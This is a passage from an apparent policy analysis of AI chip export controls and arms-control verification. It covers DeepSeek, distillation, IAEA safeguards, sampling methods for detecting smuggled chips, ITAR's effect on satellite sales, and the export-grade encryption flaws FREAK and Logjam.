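The formula suggests that even large cuts in compute delay a follower fairly little. Halving the follower's compute adds only eight months. If leakage and substitution reduce a control's effect to an 18 percent cut, as in the first example of disappointing border enforcement, the control adds just over two months. The delay is shorter if the follower's compute is growing. A follower that starts with a quarter of the leader's compute and doubles it every year would reach the leader's present level in under ten months.

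A follower can also use a method called distillation, in which it sends a stronger rival model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. DeepSeek showed how well this works when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to improve several much smaller models. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports chip controls, so it has an interest in the accusation. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the models improved.

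Distillation helps a follower catch up sooner, but it can't by itself put the follower ahead, because it requires a better model to learn from. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy institute, sees a similar limit to efficiency. He calls DeepSeek's engineering "genuinely impressive" but argues that building the next generation of models takes both efficient methods and a great deal of compute.

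Only some of the time gained from these savings is due to the controls. Efficient training saves money for everybody, so DeepSeek would probably have looked for savings even with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. It also published many of its methods, which American developers could then use on more and better hardware. And a company can copy a rival's answers whether or not it can buy chips. The assessor has to estimate how much harder Chinese developers worked on these methods because chips were scarce, and nobody has a good measure of that.

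### Whether the chip controls backfired

Critics say the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. When Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's best chips, they buy from Huawei even if its chips are worse. Huawei then has more money for research, and its customers have to help make its software work. James says sanctions give SMIC a captive AI market. Castro adds that companies can't build billion-dollar businesses on chips that a change of administration might take away, so they prefer suppliers they can count on. He notes that five years ago Chinese developers wrote their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Lind and Mastanduno think scarcity may also be making Chinese engineers more inventive, and that the controls could eventually speed up China's technological progress.

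Chinese state media agree with the critics. According to Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* (2026), years of tighter controls have sped up China's efforts to build an independent AI industry, and growing sales now pay for more research. SMIC did spend $258.4 million on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, about 8 percent of its revenue. But Beijing would like Washington to believe the controls are useless, so its media's agreement adds little to the critics' case.

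The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that favours a hard line on Beijing, defends the controls in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025). It notes that China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chip self-sufficiency part of its industrial plans in 2015, years before the 2022 controls. FDD argues that the controls make these plans harder to carry out by denying China lithography machines, advanced memory and design software. It also says that Chinese technology founders have named the controls, not a lack of money or engineers, as the main constraint on their work.

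FDD shows that the controls didn't start China's drive for self-sufficiency, but they could still have accelerated it. China's national fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, so the second round was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second. That is consistent with some acceleration, but three rounds are too few to show a trend, and Washington had already restricted sales to Huawei before the second.

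There is better evidence that compute is scarce. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November 2026 that demand for computing power still exceeded supply and that the industry expected a severe shortage of manufacturing capacity in 2027. Huawei could hardly have raised a price by 60 percent if customers had plenty of alternatives. Castro, however, says much of China's computing power is unused. Both can be true if the idle machines are old, badly connected or far from the people who need them.

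A shortage of manufacturing capacity can also delay any increase in output from a protected market. If SMIC's 7 nm lines are already full, new customers can't increase Huawei's chip production this year, only its prices and profits, which may pay for more capacity later. The controls could therefore hold back China's compute now and still increase its output in the 2030s. In the worked example, this would be a country whose factories are growing fast in year 2, and you couldn't tell from its supply that year whether the control would backfire.

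How denying China chips affects its later output depends heavily on the controls on equipment. A ban on chip sales gives Chinese factories more customers, but those factories can make fewer chips if they are also barred from buying lithography machines. Sanders expects China to eventually build its own AI chip industry, and considers stronger controls on manufacturing equipment the most important way to stop it from outcompeting America's. Critics' case is strongest against a chip ban that leaves China free to buy the machines. The United States has restricted both, though China stockpiled many of the older lithography machines before allied governments tightened their own rules.

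The two sides also disagree about what would happen if Washington lifted the controls. FDD expects Chinese companies to stockpile American chips, take them apart and learn from them while Beijing continues to favour Chinese suppliers. Beijing's limits on purchases of Nvidia chips support the prediction that it will keep favouring Chinese suppliers. If Beijing would protect Huawei from American competition anyway, the American controls add less protection than critics suppose. Critics can reply that Beijing grew so wary of American chips only because Washington kept changing the rules. In that case, imposing the controls may have been a mistake even if lifting them now wouldn't undo the damage.

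FDD says that denying China chips doesn't drive self-sufficiency but that selling them would speed it up. This could be true if Chinese engineers learn more from American chips than Chinese companies gain from the lack of competition, but FDD offers no measurements of either. Rasser argues more modestly that the controls give the United States and its allies time, which has value only if they use it. He doubts that Washington could have kept China dependent on Western technology indefinitely.

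### Data that would separate the two sides

The most useful data would be monthly counts of the working AI chips SMIC has made, broken down by process generation and starting well before the October 2022 export controls. If output grew faster after the controls than the earlier trend and the worldwide AI boom can explain, critics would have good evidence that the controls spurred domestic production. Comparing the extra output with an estimate of what Chinese companies would have imported without the controls would show whether it made up for the chips they lost.

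To allow for the boom, researchers could compare goods that foreign companies can sell to China with similar goods that they can't. Memory is an imperfect example. China can still import DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese company CXMT has become the world's fourth-largest maker of it. The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, and almost two years later no Chinese company made it in volume, though CXMT had reportedly begun an early production run. Denial hasn't produced a quick substitute here, but high-bandwidth memory is also harder to make. A better comparison would use goods that are about equally hard to make, such as different types of chipmaking machine.

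Sudden changes in American policy, such as the brief ban on Nvidia's H20 in 2025, also provide evidence. If Chinese companies ordered more from Huawei after the ban and cancelled some of those orders when the H20 returned, the ban was probably giving Huawei business. If their orders rose steadily throughout, Beijing's own policy or a lasting distrust of American supply would be a better explanation. Researchers would need dated order records from several large buyers to tell which happened.

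To test the claim that compute shortages still constrain Chinese developers, assessors would need to know how much of China's data-centre capacity is in use, what it costs to rent comparable chips in China and elsewhere, and which chips developers used for their largest training runs. They could also record how long Chinese developers take to match each leading American model on tests neither side has seen in advance. If this lag grew as the chips China bought before the controls became outdated, the case for the controls would be stronger. If it stayed the same while Chinese developers used far less compute, the controls would have done little to delay Chinese progress in model quality, although those developers might still be unable to serve as many users.

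### Military models that need little compute

Even a long delay in obtaining compute may have little effect on some weapons. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, object that American policy treats the compute behind a model as a measure of its danger, although small models can be useful in war. They report that Ukraine's armed forces use models with millions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about a thousandth as many as the smallest large language models have. Ukraine's models run on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which are roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an H200.

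Gupta and Reddie also describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A developer could probably train such a model on a handful of ordinary graphics cards. The obstacles to turning it into a working weapon would be things like getting good images, reliable sensors and a missile that can use the model's output. Limits on data-centre chips don't affect any of these.

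Gupta and Reddie show that a single figure for China's delay in AI can mislead. Large models may help much more with weapons design and cyber-espionage, for example, than with target recognition. An assessor should therefore estimate net delay separately for each military use, starting with how much compute it needs. For target recognition on a drone, net delay is probably close to zero.

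## Whether cheating is detected in time to matter

Because inspections, audits and declarations reveal what an adversary is doing but don't physically stop it, they help only if officials find out early enough to act. No inspectorate finds everything, so an assessor also has to decide how much undetected cheating would matter.

### Nitze's standard

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Critics said the Soviets could hide some of their missiles, and Nitze (1987) admitted this in *Beyond the Summit*, a speech he gave a week after the signing. He said verification was meant to detect whether the other side had exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", and to do so in time to respond. Officials later specified that the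 response should deny the violator the benefit of the violation.

Nitze didn't think a few hidden missiles would be significant. He argued that to keep them useful, the Soviets would have to test them, train crews and maintain bases, all of which the United States could detect. Six weeks later he told the Senate that the Soviets could keep a significant secret force "only at great cost and risk" (Belcher, 1988, *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented*). William Colby, a former director of the CIA, similarly said the Soviets might hide "a single weapon, or several weapons", but not an effective military force (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

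Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, cited classified American estimates to claim that the Soviets might have up to 300 missiles beyond the 650 they had declared. Nitze replied that the Soviet figures were on the whole within the range of those estimates. If Helms was right, though, the Soviets could have hidden nearly half as many missiles as they declared. Nitze's point about testing and training shows that a hidden force would decay over the years, but many of the missiles would probably still have worked in a war the following month.

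A stricter standard would have required more intrusive inspections. Nitze said that only inspections anywhere, at any time and with no right of refusal could offer hope of finding every missile, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right on American soil. Allan Krass, writing in 1985 for SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reviewed almost 40 years of arms control and concluded that timely detection of significant violations was the only standard that could support a workable system. He also noted that arguments about verification are often really about military doctrine, because people who value a slight military advantage will treat a slight violation as significant.

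The Carnegie Endowment (2020), an American research institute, says cheating must be detected before the cheating side gains a strategic advantage. The response must also be complete by then. Suppose a state needs 12 months to build a significant secret force, and inspectors visit every three months with a 50 percent chance of noticing each time. They have a 94 percent chance of noticing within the year. But if the response takes six months, only the visits in months 3 and 6 are early enough, so the chance of stopping the force in time is 75 percent. If the response takes ten months, the chance is zero because even the first visit is too late.

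### The IAEA's numbers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear material to check that states aren't using it for weapons. To give inspectors numbers to plan around, its specialist advisers proposed provisional values in 1977 for how large a loss of material matters, how quickly inspectors should detect it, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they could tolerate a false alarm (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*).

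The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses along the way. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. The agency also estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts if it had already built and tested everything else. The table compares the agency's conversion times with the detection goals that Cochran lists for states where it has not ruled out undeclared nuclear work:

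| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unused compounds such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For every material, the goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time, so a state that took material just after an inspection could finish the metal parts before the next inspection was due.

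Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, makes this objection about metal. He finds the estimate of 7 to 10 days plausible, because in 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he thinks that even a goal of ten days would leave too little time for diplomacy, because the agency's staff have to write a report and its board has to consider it before going to the UN Security Council. He also says the agency inspects less often than its own goals require, because it is short of resources and member states resist.

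Measurement error can also hide a diversion. Reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used fuel, and Cochran says their operators typically can't account for 0.5 to 1 percent of the material. A small plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, containing 1 percent plutonium, processes 800 kg of plutonium, so the error is 4 to 8 kg, up to one significant quantity. Cochran estimates that a state with a large commercial plant could take that much in about a month without detection.

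His criticism is strongest for states that already hold separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Inspections of those materials can deter a state that fears exposure, but they probably can't give other governments time to stop one that has decided to build a bomb. Keeping the material out of the country would give much more warning.

### How many items to check

Inspectors can seldom examine everything, so they usually have to detect theft from a sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of a company's declared chips is missing. A chip picked at random is in place with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent picks are all in place with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The inspector's chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

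If 1 percent of the chips are missing, 100 checks have a 63 percent chance of finding a missing chip, and 300 checks have a 95 percent chance. The size of the stock hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work about as well on a million chips as on 10,000.

Military significance, however, usually depends on the number of chips lost rather than the percentage. Suppose officials decide that losing 10,000 chips would be significant. In a stock of 1 million, that is 1 percent, and about 300 random checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. In a stock of 5 million, it is 0.2 percent, and the same chance takes about 1,500 checks. As exports grow, an inspectorate has to make more checks to keep the same chance of detecting a loss of that size.

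The formula also assumes that inspectors sample from the whole stock, but in practice they visit particular sites. Suppose all the missing chips belong to one of 100 equally large data centres, and inspectors visit ten centres and check 30 chips at each. They make 300 checks but have only a 10 percent chance of visiting the right centre. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) points out that an on-site inspection also covers only one place at one time and needs the host government's agreement.

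### When the items are fake

A cheater can replace missing items with fakes. If convincing fakes replace 80 percent of the missing chips, and each fake fools the inspector independently of the others, the effective *f* falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The chance that 300 checks expose at least one missing chip then falls from 95 to 45 percent.

Fakes are seldom independent, because a cheat usually makes them all in the same way. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the method fools the inspector's test every time and a 20 percent chance that it never does. The probability of detection with 300 checks is then 0.2 × 0.95, or 19 percent, and no number of extra checks can raise it above 20 percent. The inspector needs a different test. (The similarity can also hurt the cheat, since an inspector who exposes one fake knows what to look for in the rest.)

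The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing nuclear material from another facility for the length of an inspection. Even a perfect test of each item would not reveal the borrowing, but inspectors can counter it by visiting both facilities at once or arriving without warning.

American prosecutors allege that the smugglers in the Super Micro case used dummies too. According to the allegations described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the smugglers had already sent the real servers to China. They set out non-working replicas for the inspection, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers attached. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm.

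If the allegations are true, a larger sample would not have helped inspectors who only read the stickers. But if half of the servers at a site were dummies, switching on five chosen at random would have had a 97 percent chance of exposing at least one. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that equipment works, look for tampered labels and verify the company's representatives against credentials it submitted in advance. They add that a chip can prove its identity when powered on by using a built-in cryptographic key, which would be stronger evidence than a serial number.

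### What Iraq did not declare

Inspectors who sample a declared stock learn nothing about items the owner never declared. If every declared item is in place, *f* is zero, and the formula gives a detection probability of zero for any number of checks.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in place, while Iraqi scientists worked on uranium enrichment in buildings the inspectors didn't visit. Some of those buildings were at the same research centre near Baghdad that the inspectors were visiting. The inspectors learned the extent of the work only after Iraq had lost the war and the Security Council had given them much wider powers. Avellar and Grunewald blame the failure partly on the agency's reliance on mechanical checks at particular facilities.

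In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It could make some of the changes under its existing powers, but the rest required new legal authority from member states, which led to a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. The agency now also analyses the technically plausible ways in which a state could obtain material for a bomb. For example, a state could take used fuel from a declared store, secretly separate the plutonium in a declared plant and turn it into metal at an undeclared site. Inspectors can look for signs of every step. This analysis is much like listing an adversary's routes before choosing a safeguard.

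The reforms have not made secret plants easy to find. Cochran quotes the nuclear engineer Marvin Miller, who thought dust samples taken inside declared enrichment plants since 1995 had greatly improved the agency's chance of catching illicit work there. But Miller calculated that a secret centrifuge plant able to make about 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year would occupy only 500 square metres and draw less than 100 kilowatts. Such a plant also leaks very little that outside sensors could detect.

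### Calling chips back

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten ways to check on exported AI chips, all of which they think the United States could introduce within about a year. They rate a method "high" if sophisticated smugglers and state-backed buyers would find it difficult to evade, and "low" if a moderately resourced adversary could defeat it alone. These are some of their ratings:

| Check | Effectiveness | Access to the owner's premises or data |
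|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location check by signal delay | High | Not invasive |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Audit of compute supplied to cloud customers | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Review of export documents | Low | Not invasive |

The ratings are, as Avellar and Grunewald state, their own judgement rather than test results. They clearly assume a better inspection when they rate on-site inspection "high" than the one in the Super Micro indictment, where dummies and stickers were allegedly enough to pass. Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and the paper starts from the view that chip controls are indispensable, so sceptics might rate the methods lower.

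In a random return request, officials pick a serial number from a registry and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The officials examine the chip on their own premises, so the owner can't stage the inspection. The burden on an honest owner should be small. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that engineers already replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. Officials could also lend the owner a spare.

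The deadline is meant to show that the chip was in the country when the request arrived, but meeting it doesn't by itself prove this, because a courier could fly a chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur within a day. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring owners to use an established shipping company, to make it harder to send the chip from a forbidden place. An owner might also put the requested serial number on a different chip. Embassy staff would need training to spot this, and the authors propose starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, to limit the cost.

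Honest owners who miss the deadline would make the results harder to interpret. Suppose 2 percent do, because of holidays, customs delays or lost parcels. Out of 300 requests, about six would fail even if nobody had smuggled any chips. If 1 percent of the chips were missing, about nine would fail, and officials could easily mistake the three extra failures for bad luck. They would have to investigate each failure, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, which takes staff that BIS may not have.

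The paper mainly recommends layering the checks. Signal-delay checks would run continuously, occasional video inspections would confirm the results, and inspectors would visit high-risk sites or places where something looked wrong. Layers help most when a cheat has to defeat each one separately. If three independent checks each have a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 percent. If one bribed site manager can defeat all three by showing everyone the same false inventory, the chance is still 50 percent. For remote inspections, Avellar and Grunewald suggest combining cameras with laser scanners, as some nuclear inspectors do, because a faked video feed would not alter the laser scans.

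### Secret data centres

The Iraqi problem would arise again under an international agreement to limit AI development. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how states could police such an agreement with a proposed tamper-resistant processor, attached to each AI chip, that could prove what the chip had been used for. A cheating state could tamper with chips in a known data centre or move them to a secret one. It could also stockpile chips that lack the processor or make its own chips.

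Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors oversee chip factories and keep a registry of factories, chips and data centres, while national intelligence agencies look for violations outside the registry. They expect some small stocks of unregistered chips to escape, but doubt these would be enough to build the most powerful models. Colby makes a similar argument about hidden missiles. The argument is weaker for another kind of cheating that Aarne and Petrie consider, copying a finished model out of the protected system, because the thief might need to compromise only one chip.

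Aarne and Petrie's plan for testing new devices is much more likely to detect large-scale tampering than small-scale tampering. If inspectors thoroughly test one device in every thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but under 10 percent for a batch of 100 and 0.1 percent for a single device. Aarne and Petrie would add other layers, including randomly allocating devices to customers so that a saboteur couldn't count on receiving the compromised ones. They think very high assurance is likely given enough time, but nobody can check this until the system is built.

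AI has no agreed counterpart to the IAEA's significant quantities and conversion times. A rough one is possible, however, using the formula that Avellar and Grunewald give for auditing cloud companies. The total computation equals the number of chips, times each chip's peak speed, times the share of that speed it achieves, times the seconds it runs. Take as the threshold 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If it achieves 40 percent of that and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the results are:

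| H100s in the secret data centre | Power | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 megawatts | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 1 month |

A secret site small enough to be hard to find would be slow. A larger, faster site would need as much power as a small city and would probably take a year or more to build, during which satellites and intelligence agencies could detect it. Most of the warning time for large sites therefore comes before the chips are switched on. However, finding a data centre doesn't show what it is for, since ordinary ones look similar and also use a lot of power.

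Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies report each customer's computing twice a year. A customer with 100,000 chips could start and finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in one month, and the report might arrive five months later. To meet Nitze's standard, companies would have to report on their largest customers at least monthly. Customers could also split their work among several companies, so Avellar and Grunewald want the companies to share information.

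The threshold would fall as training became more efficient. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2036 as today, but if the compute needed for a given level of AI capability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would take about an eighth as many in two years. The 10,000-chip site could then train it in five or six weeks. Aarne and Petrie want states to monitor and renegotiate the limits on which chips an agreement covers. To support this, inspectors would need regular estimates of training efficiency.

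### After detection

Detecting a violation doesn't by itself deprive the violator of anything. Fred Iklé, a strategist at RAND who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection probably won't deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. In a 1961 article, he asked what should come after detection.

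Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Iklé distinguished restorative measures from punitive ones. Restorative measures return both sides to their military position before the agreement. A state that expects only these has little reason not to cheat, which Iklé summed up from the cheat's point of view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied, for example because the injured side begins a military build-up.

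Let *G* be the gain from cheating that goes unpunished, *P* the penalty and *q* the chance that a cheater is both caught and punished. A cheater should expect to lose only if *qP* is greater than (1 − *q*)*G*. If the response only restores the earlier situation, *P* is zero, and a cheater should expect to gain unless punishment is certain. If *G* is 100 and *q* is 95 percent, a penalty of just over 5 is enough. If inspectors catch 95 percent of cheaters but governments act on only one in ten of those cases, *q* is 9.5 percent and the penalty has to be more than 950. Perfect detection would lower that only to 900, while acting on two cases in ten would lower it to about 430.

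Iklé thought governments would often fail to act on violations. The injured country might not want to endanger more promising policies over a past violation, and he had little faith in world opinion because "memory is so short". Roberts adds that a violation may threaten only a few members of a treaty. For example, Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. Many allies also came to distrust American evidence after the Reagan administration failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan.

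Roberts is less pessimistic than Iklé, partly because treaties after 1961 set up bodies to handle violations and gave the Security Council a role. He cites the American negotiator Robert Gallucci, who credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to an agreement in the 1990s. That agreement collapsed a few years after Roberts wrote, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* includes the ability to respond to cheating among the considerations in deciding whether to sign. It describes the worst agreement as one that is hard to verify, binds the United States tightly, includes a habitual cheat and leaves Washington little power to take away the cheat's gains.

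Enforcement against chip smuggling does badly on Iklé's test. American investigators began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, but BIS didn't restrict sales to it until November 2026. If the company diverted chips, which it denies, Chinese developers could have used them for much of that time, and chips lose a good deal of their value within a few years. Avellar and Grunewald note that diverted chips are hard to trace or reclaim. Fines and prison sentences usually fall on the dealers, while the developer who ordered the chips keeps them, so the response doesn't even undo the developer's gain.

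To deter the developer, the United States would have to hurt it or the Chinese government, for example by tightening controls on chipmaking equipment after each large diversion. Iklé warned that states that want to deter violations must accept a "double sacrifice", spending more on defence while risking a faster arms race. With chips, much of the sacrifice would fall on American companies and on equipment makers in allied countries, which would lose sales.

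## What the measure does to the side that deploys it

A safeguard can cost its own side sales and research money, bring new competitors into the market, make the country's equipment less secure and provoke retaliation. Under Schelling's definition of success, all of this counts against an export control. But estimates of this harm are often too high, because it is easy to blame a control for every loss that came after it.

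### Lost sales and research money

When a control stops a sale, the supplier loses revenue that it could have spent on its next product. If the supplier loses enough, the control could shrink the technological lead it was meant to protect. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines American companies with Chinese customers that BIS had put on its lists of restricted buyers.

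They found these suppliers in a commercial database of business relationships and compared each one with American companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but not to listed buyers. The comparison ran from three years before the listing to three years after. The other companies serve as a counterfactual because tariffs or a slowdown in China would have hurt both groups.

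In the weeks after BIS listed a customer, the supplier's share price fell about 2.5 percent more than market movements would predict. That came to $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion for all 156 in the share-price data. Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent. They also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps because they feared those customers would pass the goods on, and they did not make up the loss with new customers at home or in allied countries. The listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones.

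The $130 billion reflects investors' expectations of future profits, so an assessor shouldn't add it to the lost revenue. The share-price data end in 2022, so they provide little evidence about the chip controls that began that October. The comparison may also overstate the national loss. If an unaffected American company won a customer that an affected one had dropped, the gap between them would widen by twice the value of the sale.

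There is less evidence about the effect on research. Crosignani and colleagues did not measure research spending and found no significant fall in capital spending, so their results don't show that the controls weakened American technology.

Nvidia's sales are a more recent example. Quartz's *China is banning its tech firms from buying Nvidia's chips* put the company's annual sales to China at about $17 billion, or 13 percent of its revenue, before the H20 ban of 2025. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, licensed AI chips brought in only $2.4 billion from China, about 2 percent of revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. If China had still supplied 13 percent, Nvidia would have sold up to $14.5 billion more there that quarter.

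That is a loss only if Nvidia could have made the extra chips and Beijing would have let companies buy them. Nvidia's total revenue doubled over the same year, to $115.8 billion a quarter. After the United States restricted rented compute in November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that total revenue would not change because the backlog of orders was so long, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, the rule costs Nvidia almost nothing until supply catches up with demand.

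According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, makers of chipmaking equipment had also expected the worst and warned of a "death spiral," but they seem to have done very well in the first two years of the controls. This may be partly because Chinese factories were stockpiling machines, in which case some of those sales came at the expense of later ones.

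### Satellites and new competitors

In the mid-1990s, two Chinese rockets failed while carrying American-built satellites, and the manufacturers allegedly helped China find out why. Members of Congress feared that this had also helped China's missile programme. In 1998 they passed a law that, from 1999, moved commercial satellites from Commerce Department licensing to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's stricter rules for weapons.

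Merton writes that the new controls strengthened European competitors, and so the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. The first four of those years came before the rule, and the 25 percent is also doubtful. The Aerospace Industries Association gives a nearly identical figure, but the Satellite Industry Association put the American share for 2005 at 41 percent, according to Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008).

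An official study, Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), gives the American share on three measures:

| Measure | Before the rule | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all satellites | 63% (from 1996) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (from 1994) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, in geostationary orbit only | 72% (from 1994) | 66% | 62% |

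The middle column matters because satellites take so long to build. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free*, points out that manufacturers record revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order. Customers had therefore ordered most of the satellites launched between 1999 and 2001 before the rule existed. Those years account for 11 of the 21 points lost in revenue share, 5 of the 19 points lost in all launches and 6 of the 10 points lost in geostationary launches. (The rule could still have delayed some of these satellites, which needed export licences.)

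The rule was only one cause of the rest of the fall. In the late 1990s Iridium and Globalstar launched large fleets of mostly American-made satellites, which raised the American share for a few years. Both companies then went bankrupt around the time of the dot-com crash. If we count only geostationary satellites, which excludes these fleets, the American share fell by just 4 percentage points after 2001.

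Converting the shares into money helps test the industry's claims. World satellite revenue averaged about $10 billion a year from 2002 to 2006, so the 10 points of revenue share lost after 2001 were worth about $1 billion a year. Companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory that ITAR had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales of all space products over four years, or about $590 million a year. Breaking Defense cites an Aerospace Industries Association estimate of $21 billion for 1999 to 2009. That is about $2 billion a year, which would mean the rule caused nearly the whole 21-point fall. Issue Number One (2012) reports almost the same sum as an annual loss, which can't be right because it is twice the size of the world market.

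The best evidence against the rule comes from new orders, which can respond to a rule change immediately. American companies won 75 percent of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites between 1995 and 1999 but only 38 percent in the first seven months of 2000, according to Via Satellite (2000). Seven months is a small sample in a business with a few dozen orders a year. Still, The Space Review reports that no Chinese operator bought a satellite subject to American export rules after the change. The rule probably reduced American companies' sales, especially in China, but it explains well under half of a fall from 73 to 25 percent.

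The rule also gave foreign companies a reason to stop using American parts. The State Department refused fewer than 1 percent of ITAR applications between 2003 and 2006, but approval was slow. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began to market "ITAR-free" satellites. A European manufacturer also removed American components from the design of a star tracker, an instrument that works out a satellite's orientation from the stars. Europe's share of commercial communications satellites launched rose from 9 percent before the rule to 23 percent in 2002–2006.

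Europe had other reasons to build up its space industry, such as its Galileo navigation system. Hoffner reports that Alcatel's successor, Thales, had scrapped all the ITAR-free satellites by 2013. American investigators found that the most profitable model had never been ITAR-free, because American suppliers had shipped parts for it without licences.

In 2011 William Reinsch, a former head of American export controls, said the U.S. satellite industry's market share was "permanently lost" (Via Satellite, *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*, 2011). Two years later the American share of revenue reached 69 percent, with ITAR still in force. Hoffner treats this as strong evidence that the rule did little harm. But the revenue figures include government satellites, so Pentagon purchases could have raised the American share even if foreign customers stayed away.

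### Weak ciphers that outlived the rule

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, partly so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign communications. Web software companies therefore included a weaker "export-grade" option. To connect securely, a browser and a website first agree on a secret key. Export mode protected this step with numbers of at most 512 bits, short enough for an intelligence agency to break but too long for an ordinary criminal of the time.

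The US government relaxed the restrictions in 2000, but many programmers left the export option in their software. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker on the same wireless network as a user could intercept the browser's opening message and change it to request an export-grade key. About a third of websites with trusted security certificates, including the National Security Agency's, still supplied these keys, and a programming error made several major browsers accept them even though they had asked for strong encryption. The attacker could then break the key with several hours of rented computing, for about $100, and read the traffic.

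Researchers announced a similar flaw, Logjam, that May. It affected Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key. The attack required no programming error in the browser, because the protocol provided no reliable way to detect the altered request. Most of the vulnerable websites used the same 512-bit prime number. After about a week of computation on that number, an attacker could break individual connections in a minute or two.

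The export rule had let Americans use strong encryption at home, but the flaws exposed them as much as anyone else. Website owners were partly responsible because they had had 15 years to turn off the weak export mode, but without the rule, programmers would have had no reason to build it. There is little public evidence that criminals used either flaw on a large scale. A weakness in a chip could be worse, because a software update can't always fix hardware.

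### The H20 dispute

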